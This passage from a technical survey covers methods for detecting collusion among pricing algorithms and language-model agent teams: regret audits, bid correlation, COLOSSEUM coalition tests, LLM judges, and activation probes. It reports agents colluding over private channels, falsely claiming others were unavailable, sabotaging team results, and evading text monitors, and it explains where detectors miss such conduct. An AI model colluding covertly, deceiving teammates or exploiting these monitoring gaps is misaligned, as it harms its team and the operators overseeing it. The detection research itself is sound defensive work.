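Finally, the auditor chooses a target r, adds an error margin to the estimated regret, and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose pessimistic regret is at most r at its true cost will very probably pass. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every cost in the range will very probably fail. Sellers between these two cases may pass or fail.

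Passing the audit therefore means that the prices are compatible with competition for some cost in the range. An algorithm can fail because it colludes, because it is bad at finding profitable prices, or because it has experimented too little for the audit to tell. Hartline and colleagues would make failing the audit a violation in itself, on the grounds that good algorithms that can pass are readily available. That is stricter than current US law, under which tacit collusion without an express agreement is generally legal.

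The amount of data needed is the main practical obstacle. Let k be the number of possible prices, P the highest price, q the smallest probability of any price the algorithm uses, and α the accepted chance of error. The 2025 guarantee requires

T ≥ 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/q + 1)²

With five prices up to 1, a target of 0.05, a smallest probability of 10% and an error chance of 5%, the audit needs about 16.7 million rounds. Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that pace, the audit would take about 318 years. The formula gives a worst-case bound, but the error margin in the pass rule comes from the same calculation, so even a seller with an estimated regret of zero would need at least a quarter of that time to pass. The authors accept that the audit suits markets with very frequent transactions. They leave open how to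 run it continuously, which raises the problem of repeated testing.

The refinement includes a simulation in which collusion passes the audit. Two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with at most 0.50 and 0.55 under competition. At its true cost, the first seller had an estimated regret of about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. When the auditor allowed a cost of 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller looked competitive, even though its program had been given the true cost. An auditor therefore needs outside evidence on costs, such as invoices or the settings logged by a software vendor.

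The comparison uses only the regret estimate. These sellers experimented so little that, with a million rounds, the formula gives an error margin above 100 in a market where no price exceeds 1. No seller, collusive or competitive, could therefore have passed the full test. The 2024 paper is theoretical and the 2025 paper uses only simulated sellers, so neither reports an error rate from a live market.

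### Comparing prices with those of competing learners

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) shifts the focus from prices to the people who configure the software. A Q-learner has three settings: how fast it learns, how often it tries a random price, and how much weight it gives future profit. The paper treats the choice of settings as a game between two designers, each trying to maximise their own program's profit.

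They gave each designer 1,000 combinations of settings and simulated each of the million pairings 40 times, with 40,000 rounds per run. In the underlying market, the seller with the lower price gets all the customers. The designers' game had one equilibrium, a pair of settings where neither designer would gain by changing only their own. At this equilibrium, both programs have a learning rate of 0.12, choose a random price 27.8% of the time, and value the next round's profit at 22% of the present round's. Their prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

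Carissimo and colleagues conclude that the steady high prices in earlier simulations needed settings that no designer would choose independently. On this view, apparent tacit collusion between programs is explicit collusion between designers, or the work of a platform that supplies software to both sides. The argument holds only if designers search for the best settings. Two firms that left a software product on its default settings could end up far from the equilibrium without any agreement.

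The proposed test compares the observed prices with simulated equilibrium prices. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the equilibrium learners charge 2 or less in 70% of rounds and a watched seller does so in 30%, the gap at that price is 0.40, so the statistic is at least 0.40. The auditor checks in turn whether the prices are noisy, whether the two sellers' prices look alike, and whether their average is near the bottom of the range. Prices that meet all three conditions are compatible with equilibrium.

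Prices can fail a condition without being collusive. For example, the procedure rejects perfectly steady competitive prices, because the equilibrium learners never stop experimenting. The usual significance levels for the statistic assume independent observations, but a learner's successive prices are not independent, so an auditor would have to estimate the false-positive rate from many simulated runs.

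The only market data the test needs are prices, but simulating the baseline requires knowing what kind of algorithm set them. Carissimo and colleagues say their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use. The baseline also depends on what the algorithms' designers want. If they care only about profit after training has ended, the equilibrium rate of random prices rises to 44% and the weight on the next round's profit to 99%. Carissimo and colleagues do not report the test's recall or false-positive rate, and all their data come from simulations.

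### Strategy graphs

A price history shows what a program did in the situations that occurred, but not how it would respond to a price cut that no rival ever made. Eschenbaum and Meylahn assume that the auditor can test a frozen copy of each seller's program in such hypothetical situations, without seeing its code or training data.

The auditor lists every possible pair of last prices and queries both programs for their next prices. Each pair becomes a point in a graph, with an arrow to the pair that follows it. From any point, the arrows eventually lead to an attractor, which is either a single pair that repeats or a cycle of pairs.

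With three possible prices, there are nine points. In the simplest competitive case, all nine arrows lead directly to the point where both sellers charge the low price. In a typical collusive case, both sellers keep charging the high price. After any deviation, both charge the low price for one period as punishment and then return to the high price. Seven of the nine arrows therefore lead to the low-price point. The other two start at the low-price and high-price points and lead to the high-price point.

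Two measures capture this difference. Maximum betweenness is the largest number of points whose routes to the attractor pass through a single point outside it, counting that point itself. It is 1 in the competitive case and 8 in the collusive one. Attractor in-degree is the number of arrows that enter the attractor, averaged over its points if the attractor is a cycle. It is 9 in the competitive case and 2 in the collusive one. The auditor can compute both measures without estimating costs or demand, and without knowing which point stands for which price.

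Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested the measures on 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners, each choosing among fifteen prices. Maximum betweenness had a correlation of 0.67 with the collusion index, and attractor in-degree a correlation of −0.67. In the most collusive runs, nearly every route passed through a single point. The correlations kept the same signs for another learning algorithm and for the rematched sellers. But a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half the variation in the index, and part of that correlation comes from pooling patient sellers with impatient ones. Among sellers that valued next period's profit half as much as current profit, the correlation for betweenness was only 0.27.

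The measures have no established threshold, so an auditor cannot yet turn them into alarms with a stated error rate. They also miss collusion in which one deviation leads to low prices forever, because prices then have no route back to the high price. Of the 101 equilibria in the three-price market, 27 have this form and look competitive on the graph, but the trained programs almost never learned them.

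The number of questions grows quickly, from 225 for two sellers with fifteen prices and a memory of one period to more than 11 million for three sellers with a memory of two periods. A program that keeps learning has a different graph after each update, so the audit is better suited to checks before release than to continuous monitoring. The auditor must also confirm that the copy is the program in use. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning about products that behave differently under test. The method requires one fixed answer per situation, which a language-model seller that chooses its words partly at random does not give. All the evidence so far comes from simulations.

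Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishment more directly by making one simulated seller cut its price and recording how the other reacted. They measured how similar the reactions of trained programs were to one another and how much they differed from those of untrained programs. This method too requires control over the programs. Citing Epivent and Lambin (2024), Conjeaud and colleagues also note that a reaction that looks like punishment is not always a sign of collusion, because some learning sellers react to a price rise in the same way as to a cut, even when they have settled on prices below the competitive level.

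### What one agent's prices cannot reveal

Agents can sometimes coordinate profitably without changing any agent's own prices. Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Each bids 0 half the time and 1 the other half.

| How the bids relate | Pairs of bids | Average highest bid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, 1 and 1, each 25% | 0.75 |
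| Perfectly matched | 0 and 0, 1 and 1, each 50% | 0.50 |

When the bidders match their bids, the seller loses a third of its revenue. But each bidder's record is half zeros and half ones whether or not they match bids, so an auditor who looks at one bidder at a time can't detect the matching.

Xu and colleagues prove that if conduct changes only how the agents' bids relate to one another, and not any agent's own history, any test of a single agent's bids raises an alarm exactly as often as it does for honest bidders. A test with a 5% false-positive rate therefore has 5% recall, and more data does not help. In their simulations, statistics on one bidder had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55, while a test on pairs of bidders detected the same conduct almost every time once it was strong enough.

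The result limits what an auditor can conclude from a clean record, but price screens can still be useful. The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study raised their prices, and a screen with a good benchmark can detect that. The limit also applies to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison when the auditor uses it on one seller's prices.

The proof does not cover the calibrated-regret audit, because the audit is not a price-level test. Xu and colleagues argue that the audit would still miss the same conduct. Honest bidders in a noisy market already have some regret, because part of their bidding is random. In the cases Xu and colleagues checked numerically, matching the bids did not raise regret above that level, so any threshold that honest bidders pass would also pass the matched bidders. They leave the general claim as a conjecture.

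### Testing whether agents' bids move together

A test of joint dependence uses the bids of two or more agents from the same rounds. For the two bidders above, an analyst could shift one bidder's log in time, as in the previous section, and recompute the average highest bid. The average is 0.50 when the logs are aligned and about 0.75 when one is shifted. In a real auction, the analyst first estimates how much of each bid is explained by public information, such as the size of the order, and then checks whether the unexplained parts of two bidders' bids rise and fall together.

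Xu and colleagues applied this to language models. They gave each of twenty models from nineteen developers three sets of instructions, and let the resulting sixty agents bid for 200 rounds at each of several levels of randomness. The agents exchanged no messages. At a low level of randomness, the unexplained part of the bids had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents built on the same model (95% interval 0.030 to 0.078), and almost no correlation between agents built on different models.

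Those figures come from the strictest analysis, which controlled for everything the agents knew about the orders. Controlling for only two of the six features would have given 0.110 for agents on the same model and 0.023 for agents on different models, but part of that apparent coordination would have been a common response to public facts. The effect also varied between developers, from −0.05 to 0.17, and weakened as the agents' choices became more random.

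Two firms that buy the same model, or share a supplier, a data feed or a source of costs, can bid somewhat alike without agreeing to or even knowing of each other. The seller may lose money in all these cases, but the correlation between bids is not enough to tell whether anyone arranged it.

This is the only test in the group that Xu and colleagues also tried on a live market with automated bidding. The market is a continuous online auction in which specialist bidders called builders compete to supply the next block of transactions on the Ethereum blockchain. Bids and bidders' identities are public. The researchers analysed 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days.

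Most pairs of builders had no known link, yet their bids were often strongly correlated. After excluding pairs known to have the same operator, Xu and colleagues had to set the threshold at a correlation of 0.81 to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The threshold fell to 0.50 when they also excluded pairs that submitted their bids at the same moments. The average correlation between agents on the same language model, 0.053, would be far below both thresholds. The two results come from different settings, since block builders do not run language models, but they suggest that weak coordination could easily go unnoticed in a market where lawful bidders already behave alike.

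A longer record would not solve this, because more rounds shrink the correlations that arise by chance towards zero but do not remove the shared causes. Among 55 pairs with at least 3,000 rounds in common, a thirtyfold increase in the data cut the chance level from 0.153 to 0.028, while the observed level stayed near 0.9. As with reference runs, hidden collusion among the remaining pairs would make the thresholds too high.

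Xu and colleagues estimate that five builders who stayed just below the detection threshold could take about 4.6% of the auction sellers' revenue, or 10.6% without the two clean-up steps. However, the first pairs that such a screen would flag are lawful. Five pairs of identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but each pair belonged to a single operator.

Xu and colleagues therefore suggest using the correlations to estimate how many independent bidders a market has. The pairwise test did well at recognising identities that share an operator, with an AUROC of 0.951, but the interval is wide (0.754 to 0.993) because the known cases involve only six operators. In one day's data, 40 bidding identities belonged to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities raised the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration that reaches 1 for a monopoly,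 from 0.07 to 0.23. A regulator can act on that figure without first proving collusion, for example by looking more closely at who controls the largest group.

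## Detecting collusion from the messages and actions of agent teams

The operator of an agent team usually has more evidence than a market authority. Because it set the task, it can often calculate how good each result is for the team, and it can read the messages the agents use to plan their work. COLOSSEUM, by Nakamura and colleagues, is a set of tests covering ticket assignment, patient transfers and meeting schedules. It scores actions and messages separately, and the two scores often don't match.

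### Scoring a team's choices

In the ticket tests, each agent has its own skills and free hours, which the others can't see. The agents talk for several rounds, and then each one claims a ticket or skips. A formula awards points for every claimed ticket, with more for urgent ones. It subtracts a cost that depends on how well the agent's skills fit the ticket, and a penalty whenever two agents claim the same one. The team's result is the sum of the agents' individual rewards:

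F(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … + rₙ(x)

Here x lists all the agents' choices, and rᵢ is agent i's share of the reward. Computer scientists call this a distributed constraint optimisation problem. Because each agent chooses only once, an auditor can put a different choice into the formula to work out what it would have earned, without running the agents again.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D must each claim one of five tickets. Ticket 1 is worth 10 points to C and 8 to A. Ticket 2 is worth 6 to C and 5 to A. Ticket 3 suits only B, ticket 4 suits only D, and ticket 5 is worth little to anyone. An agent that claims a ticket another agent has taken loses more points than any ticket earns. In a normal run, the team earns the maximum of 29 points.

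In a second run, A and B agree in private that A should get ticket 1. B announces that it will take ticket 2, to keep that ticket free as a fallback for A. A gets ticket 1, C settles for ticket 5, and B takes ticket 3 as before.

| Agent | Normal run | Run with collusion | Best choice still open | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticket 2, 5 points | Ticket 1, 8 points | Ticket 1, 8 points | 0 |
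| B | Ticket 3, 7 points | Ticket 3, 7 points | Ticket 3, 7 points | 0 |
| C | Ticket 1, 10 points | Ticket 5, 2 points | Ticket 2, 6 points | 4 |
| D | Ticket 4, 7 points | Ticket 4, 7 points | Ticket 4, 7 points | 0 |
| Team | 29 points | 24 points | | |

The overall regret, here 5 points, is the team's loss compared with the normal outcome. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition of two or more agents Δ-collusive if it lowers the team's result by at least Δ, so A and B are Δ-collusive for any Δ up to 5. But two confused agents could lower the result just as much.

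The next measure therefore looks at who bears the loss. As in pricing, an agent's own regret takes the others' choices as fixed. C could have had 6 points from ticket 2 but earned 2, so its regret is 4. Coalition advantage is the mean regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the mean regret of those inside it:

advantage = (4 + 0)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2

Here the colluders have low regret, and high regret among the other agents is the sign of collusion. In the pricing audit, by contrast, a seller's own high regret counted against it.

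Coalition advantage detects victims who were misled into a poor choice, but it can miss victims whose good options the coalition took first. If C had noticed that ticket 2 was free and taken it, the team would have earned 28 points. A would still have had 3 points more than in the normal run and C 4 fewer, but the coalition advantage would have been zero because no agent could have done better by switching alone.

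The signs of collusion also depend on the coalition's aim. In the hospital tests, Nakamura and colleagues gave coalitions several kinds of hidden instruction and scaled regret from 0 to 1. Some coalitions included the agent that controls shared supplies. When these coalitions favoured themselves, with or without orders to stay covert, overall regret remained between 0.04 and 0.09, as in honest teams, so an alarm on overall regret alone would have missed them. The coalitions' own regret was between 0.02 and 0.08, and they usually gained an advantage. When coalitions were told to damage the team at any cost, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3, but the coalitions suffered too, so an alarm on coalition advantage could miss this sabotage. Each setting had only five random seeds, so the ranges are rough.

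### Scoring messages with a language-model judge

Action scores are available only after the agents have made their choices, but a second language model can read the agents' earlier messages as they arrive. COLOSSEUM's judge, GPT-5.4 in most tests, scores each set of messages from 0 to 5 under three sets of instructions, and the final score is the average. Under the first set, the judge assesses whether collusion occurred; under the second, whether agents tried to tamper with decisions made on other channels; and under the third, whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. On the scale for the most general question, 0 means no evidence of collusion, 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, and 5 means that collusion is central to the discussion.

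To check the judge, Nakamura and colleagues had three people rate the same 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. They compared the judge's ranking with the median human rating, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical order and 0 for no relation. The correlation was 0.67 for the general question, 0.37 for tampering and 0.42 for manipulation. The raters also agreed with one another most on the general question.

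A single human rater did not agree with the other two raters significantly better than the judge did. But with 36 transcripts, only a large difference would have been significant, and on tampering the judge scored 0.42 against 0.66 for a human. The sample was also easier to rank than a live stream in which nearly every transcript is innocent, because it contained equal numbers of transcripts with low, medium and high judge scores.

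The scores depend on which model judges the conversation. The smaller GPT-5.4-nano gave lower scores to the same kind of conversation, so an operator who switches to a cheaper judge has to set the threshold again. Writing style may also affect the scores. Nakamura and colleagues examined why some models' scores rose more than others'. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose score had not changed, wrote short, direct messages, while models with higher scores, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer messages and were more willing to coordinate.

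Text monitors can also miss a lot of collusion when the operator tolerates few false alarms. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that, at a 5% false-positive rate, 31 of 36 monitor configurations caught fewer than half of the cases in which agents succeeded in covertly identifying a partner.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues used both scores to test whether ordinary models collude when they have the chance. They gave two randomly chosen agents in a team a private channel and compared the result with the same task on a single public channel. The instructions did not hint at collusion. They tested 19 language models this way, with ten random seeds each. In a second version, they told the pair to maximise its joint reward.

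| Result | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (57.89%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 (10.53%) | 15 of 19 (78.95%) |
| Correlation between the two changes | −0.243 | −0.143 |

The figure of 57.89%, or 11 of 19 models, is weak evidence that the private channel increases a model's advantage. If the channel made no difference, each model's advantage would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and it would rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about 32% of the time. It would rise in 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the result with the explicit instruction.

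A count also ignores the size of each change, so Nakamura and colleagues test the average change in an appendix. Without an instruction to collude, the average coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19, p = 0.248), which is compatible with no effect on actions. The average judge score rose by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71, p = 0.00002), an increase that chance alone is very unlikely to produce.

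The paper's main text interprets the uninstructed runs mostly as hidden collusion, in which the agents' actions change but their messages show no sign of it. The appendix, however, concludes that the collusion is mainly attempted and appears in the messages. The significance tests support the appendix's conclusion.

Even the rise in the judge score may not reflect bad intentions. Half a point is a small increase on a scale where 2 can still mean normal cooperation. In a message the paper cites as an example of uninstructed collusion, one agent claims a poster task, agrees that its partner should take another, and suggests that they avoid duplicates. On a public channel, this would look like good teamwork. The private channel also let the pair communicate more, and Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. A control with a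 second public channel would help separate the two.

The correlation of −0.243 is also too uncertain to support a conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.24 (p = 0.32), so the true relation could be clearly negative, absent or weakly positive. Each model counts as one data point, so the correlation measures whether models whose messages changed most also changed most in their actions. It doesn't measure whether suspicious messages in a particular run predict harmful actions in that run, which an operator would rather know.

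Nakamura and colleagues then extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50 seeds. The private channel raised the model's coalition advantage by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30, one-sided p = 0.022) and its judge score by only 0.13. This is the best evidence in the study that uninstructed agents can gain an advantage while their messages barely change. But the researchers chose this model because its advantage was already high in the first test. If the 50 seeds include the original ten, that choice inflates the estimate. They call the result exploratory and did not repeat the test with other models.

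### Collusion in words and in actions

Some coalitions talk about colluding but gain little from it. A pair of Kimi K2 agents in the ticket tests had instructions to collude but gained no significant advantage. Nakamura and colleagues then let the colluders choose first, to check whether the other agents had been taking the best tickets before them. The pair still did no better, although better choices were available.

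Colluders also interfered with each other. Coalitions that tried to steer the rest of the team sometimes ended up with more regret than coalitions that used no persuasion, up to 2.65 times as much when they claimed authority and up to 2.77 times as much when they offered favours. This happened because the colluders converged on the same attractive ticket and incurred the penalty for duplicate claims.

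An operator may still want an alarm in such cases, because the next attempt could succeed. But the alarm should report a plan, and the action score should determine how much harm to record. If the operator adds the message score to the action score, a plan that agents discussed openly but that had no effect can rank above a barely mentioned plan that seriously harmed the team.

A coalition advantage without suspicious messages can also have an innocent explanation. Suppose two agents use a private channel only to compare their skills, and each then picks a ticket that suits it better. Their regret falls while everyone else's stays the same, so the coalition advantage rises without anyone losing. To check for harm, the operator can test whether the other agents earned less than in matched runs without the channel. In the earlier example, C earned 8 points less than in the normal run, a loss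 that would not have occurred if two agents had only compared skills.

Agents may also coordinate in ways the judge doesn't recognise. The action score is useful here because it doesn't depend on the messages.

Reading messages early can prevent harm. Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini monitor the private channel of a coalition that had been instructed to collude. Whenever the monitor flagged an agreement, it reported it to the whole team on the public channel. Over 40 seeds, the average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42, a difference of 3.38 (interval 0.71 to 6.06, p = 0.014).

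That monitor's instructions were to flag any private agreement between two or more agents about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. This rule is so broad that two honest agents who used the channel to avoid duplicate work would also have raised an alarm. It suits a team that should make all such agreements in public. Before using it on a team whose members may talk in private, the operator would need to know the false-positive rate, which this test did not measure because every coalition in it had instructions to collude.

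False statements are another clue to collusion. In the four-agent example, B announced that it would take ticket 2 and then took ticket 3. One such mismatch may be a change of plan, but a pair of agents is worth investigating if each one's mismatches repeatedly help the other. Other agents can check some statements before acting on them. In the meeting tests, colluders falsely claimed that another participant was unavailable. When every agent could see a reliable record of that participant's availability, the number that believed the claim fell from 8 of 40 to none.

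### When nobody knows who is colluding

Every figure for coalition advantage so far depends on knowing which agents form the coalition. Nakamura and colleagues knew because they chose the pair. An operator watching a live team usually doesn't know, so must compute the score for every pair and look at the highest.

A team of six has 15 pairs. If each pair had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the pairs were independent, an innocent team would have a 54% chance of raising at least one. The scores of overlapping pairs are not independent, so the figure will differ, but a threshold set for a single known pair is still too low. The operator should record the highest pair score in each innocent reference run and set the threshold from those maximums. Checking for larger coalitions adds more combinations and requires a higher threshold still.

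Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, developed a way of ranking all pairs for poker. For every move, they estimate how much it changed each player's expected winnings, and add up these changes by who made the move and who gained or lost. In their worked example, A's moves gain B 8 points and cost C 5, while B's moves gain A 13 and cost C 7. Their marginal impact score adds up how much better each member of a pair treats its partner than the other player:

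(8 − (−5)) + (13 − (−7)) = 33

The scores of the other two pairs were negative, so A and B would go to the top of an investigator's list.

Looking only at winnings would have missed some colluders. The 14 programs included a strong and a weak pair of colluders. The members of the weak pair still lost about 11.5 and 11.9 thousandths of a standard stake per hand, compared with 14.8 for an honest program of the same skill. There were also accidental colluders, which always favoured the player in the seat to their left or right, whoever it was. They are useful for testing a detector because they can help another player without any arrangement.

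Mazrooei and colleagues present the method as a way to choose which pairs human investigators should examine first, not as a test of whether a given pair colludes with statistical significance. Each three-player combination played a million hands, while an agent team may complete a project only once. The method also needs a good estimate of expected winnings at every point in the game, which is hard to obtain for open-ended office work.

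Coalition advantage also requires rewards to decompose, meaning that the operator can divide the team's result into individual shares. This is easy when each agent completes its own ticket. If four agents write a report together and the client gives it one grade, the operator can measure a drop in the grade but can't tell whose regret rose. In most of the tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the whole team ran on the same model, and all the tests covered only a single round of choices. A coalition that accepts a loss this week in return for a favour next week would look harmless, or even like a victim, in a one-round score.

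### Measuring whether actions depend on one another

When the operator has no formula for rewards, it can still test whether knowing one agent's action helps to predict another's. Mutual information measures this in bits. For actions x and y of two agents,

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

where p(x,y) is how often the two actions occur together, and p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurs overall. It is zero when the actions are independent. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also works for choices without a natural order and for any pattern of dependence.

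Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors each use every move a third of the time. If they choose independently, the mutual information between their moves is zero. If the second player, by prior agreement, plays the same move as the first in half the rounds and chooses at random in the rest, it is 0.33 bits. If the second player always matches the first, it is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three equally common moves.

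*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) reports that mutual information between players' actions is a good indicator of collusion. The method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors and was extended to poker. Such games suit the method because the players are rivals and the rules usually forbid them to share information. Language-model agents on a team share a task and have good reason to coordinate, so mutual information between their actions is much harder to interpret.

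The rock-paper-scissors example also shows that coordination need not hurt anyone. If a third player chooses at random and plays separately against each of the other two, it will on average win a third of its contests, draw a third and lose a third, whether or not the other two copy each other. Copying makes the mutual information between their actions as high as it can be, but leaves the third player no worse off. Mutual information is calculated only from the frequencies of actions, so it doesn't measure who gained or lost.

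For the same reason, it can miss harm. If a monitor starts recording after two sellers have settled on a constant high price, neither price varies and the mutual information is zero. Counting matching choices can also mislead. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) compares two histories of a prisoner's dilemma, one competitive and one collusive, that each have ten matching rounds. It also proves that learning agents in this game never come to prefer collusion if their choices are entirely uncorrelated in the long run. Correlation is therefore necessary for collusion to emerge in that model, but it isn't enough to show that agents are colluding.

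Short records can make independent agents look coordinated. Over 50 rounds, two independent rock-paper-scissors players would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.06 bits on average, because chance makes some pairs of moves more common than others. This bias grows with the number of possible actions. Comparing the estimate with estimates from shuffled logs corrects for it.

### Information that only the group provides

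Riedl's study extends the analysis beyond pairs of simultaneous actions. Groups of ten agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target, and the study measured how much information their current guesses gave about the group's future behaviour. It divided this information into parts, including redundancy, which either of two agents provides alone, and synergy, which only the two together provide.

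For example, suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the group's next total is too high exactly when their guesses match. Neither guess alone helps predict whether the next total will be too high, but the two together determine it, which is one bit of synergy. If instead the agents' random guesses are always the same, and that shared guess determines whether the next total is too high, each guess provides the same bit, so the information is redundant.

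Riedl's practical criterion compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess, and t is the round. A positive S means that the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Redundancy can push S far below zero. If ten agents all provide the same bit of information about the next error, and the group's current error does too, S is 1 − 10 = −9. A detector based on S could therefore miss the simplest form of coordination, in which all the agents act in unison.

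The criterion was also weak as an alarm for individual groups. At a 5% significance level, it flagged about 3.5% of them, no more than expected by chance. The evidence was strong only when Riedl combined the results from all 600 groups. Combined results are good enough for studying a type of system, but an operator has to decide about one team at a time.

A second test, which measures synergy between pairs of agents, flagged about 32% of groups when it sorted guesses into two categories and 20% when it sorted them into three. The two-category version flagged 18% of groups advised to think about what others might do, 37% of groups with plain instructions, and 44% of groups with invented personalities alone.

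Riedl's third test supports the opposite conclusion. It measures how well the present guesses of three agents predict the group's next error. After correction for chance, only the advised groups had clearly positive scores. Adding a third agent to the most informative pair provided almost no extra information, so a search through pairs would have found most of the coordination in this game. All the results come from a single task, however, and coalitions elsewhere could depend on three or more agents at once. Riedl warns that the pairwise test would miss such patterns.

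The measures also did not reliably show whether coordination was useful. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this to mean that agents need to balance a shared aim with complementary roles. A team can therefore score high while doing exactly what its operator wants.

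An operator with a reward formula can use dependence measures to choose which agents to examine, then use regret to check whether anyone lost. Without a formula, the operator can tell from an alarm only that some agents' actions are linked, and a reviewer has to look for harm in the messages or in what happened to the people affected.

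## Detecting collusion from the internal activations of models

Agents can collude without writing anything suspicious. An operator that runs the models itself can also examine their internal activations, the numbers each model computes while it writes. HELIOS, a framework by Rose and colleagues, uses these activations to give each agent a suspicion score, then combines the scores into one figure for the group.

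### What a linear probe computes

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen3-32B, one of the four open-weight models in the study, has 64 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

A linear probe reduces that list to one number by taking a weighted sum. To find the weights, researchers collect activations from agents that colluded and agents that did not, and rescale each number so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Logistic regression, a standard method of classification, then finds the weights that best separate the two sets. If z is an agent's rescaled activations and d is the list of weights, scaled to length one, the agent's suspicion score is

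s = z · d = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An agent with activations of 1.5 and 1.5 would score 2.1, and an agent with 0.5 and −0.5 would score 0.1.

Rose and colleagues take the activations at the last token of an agent's public message, when the model has processed everything before it, including the agent's private instructions. They fit a separate probe for each model, using five layers near the middle. They also tried five other kinds of classifier. On Qwen3-32B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.56 for a small neural network.

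### Combining the agents' scores

Let s₍₁₎ be the highest score in a group of four, s₍₂₎ the next highest, and so on. The simplest group statistic is the highest score:

peak = s₍₁₎

The second statistic is the average of the top two scores minus the average of the rest:

gap = (s₍₁₎ + s₍₂₎)/2 − (s₍₃₎ + s₍₄₎)/2

The third doesn't use the suspicion scores. It measures how similar the agents' full lists of activations are, using the cosine of the angle between each pair of lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For n agents,

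alignment = [2 / (n(n − 1))] · Σ cos(zᵢ, zⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Alignment can't be calculated from suspicion scores alone, so to include it in the table we assume that each agent has only two activations, one equal to its suspicion score and the other always 1.

| Suspicion scores | Peak | Gap | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 0.1, −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 2.1, 0.2, 0, −0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.67 |
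| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The peak is the same whether one agent or two have high scores, although one agent can't collude alone. It would also miss a group in which every colluder's score is only slightly raised. The gap is smaller when only one agent stands out, but it is zero when all four scores are high, so it would miss a team in which everyone colludes. Alignment would also miss such a team, and in this example it barely separates two high scores from one. It is also unclear in advance whether colluders' activations should be more or less similar to each other than honest agents' are.

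Rose and colleagues tested two more statistics that need a second round of training on whole runs. Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' full activations in order of suspicion, compresses them to 50 numbers and classifies the result. The Asymmetry Probe classifies a run from the variance, range, gap and mean of its four scores. Because it includes the mean, it can in principle flag a group whose four agents all score 2.0.

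### Why no statistic is best for every group

If an operator knew the exact probability distributions of scores with and without collusion, the best test would use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed scores under collusion divided by their probability without it. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, this test has the highest recall of all tests with the same false-positive rate.

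An operator rarely knows which agents might be colluding or how much their scores would rise. One response is to compute the likelihood ratio for the group and the rise in scores that fit the data best, which gives a generalised likelihood-ratio test. Rose and colleagues show that the peak is such a test if exactly one agent's score is raised, and the gap is such a test if exactly two of four are raised by the same amount. Both proofs assume that scores are independent and follow a normal distribution. If σ is the standard deviation of an honest agent's score, the ratio for the gap is

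exp(gap² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the ratio is about 7.4 for two high scores in the table, 2.3 for one, and 1 for four, where a ratio of 1 means no evidence.

A generalised test is not guaranteed to be the best. In the following invented example, there are 100 agents, whose scores vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when nobody colludes. Each test has a 5% false-positive rate.

| Colluders | Recall of the highest score | Recall of the average score |
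|---|---|---|
| 2 agents, each 4 points higher than normal | 95% | 20% |
| 40 agents, each 0.7 points higher than normal | 20% | 88% |

The highest score works well when a few agents collude obviously, and the average works well when many collude faintly. Rose and colleagues find a similar tradeoff over time, where the maximum across rounds suits rare but strong collusion and the sum suits frequent but weak collusion. They know of no test that is best for every possible group, and think it unlikely that one exists.

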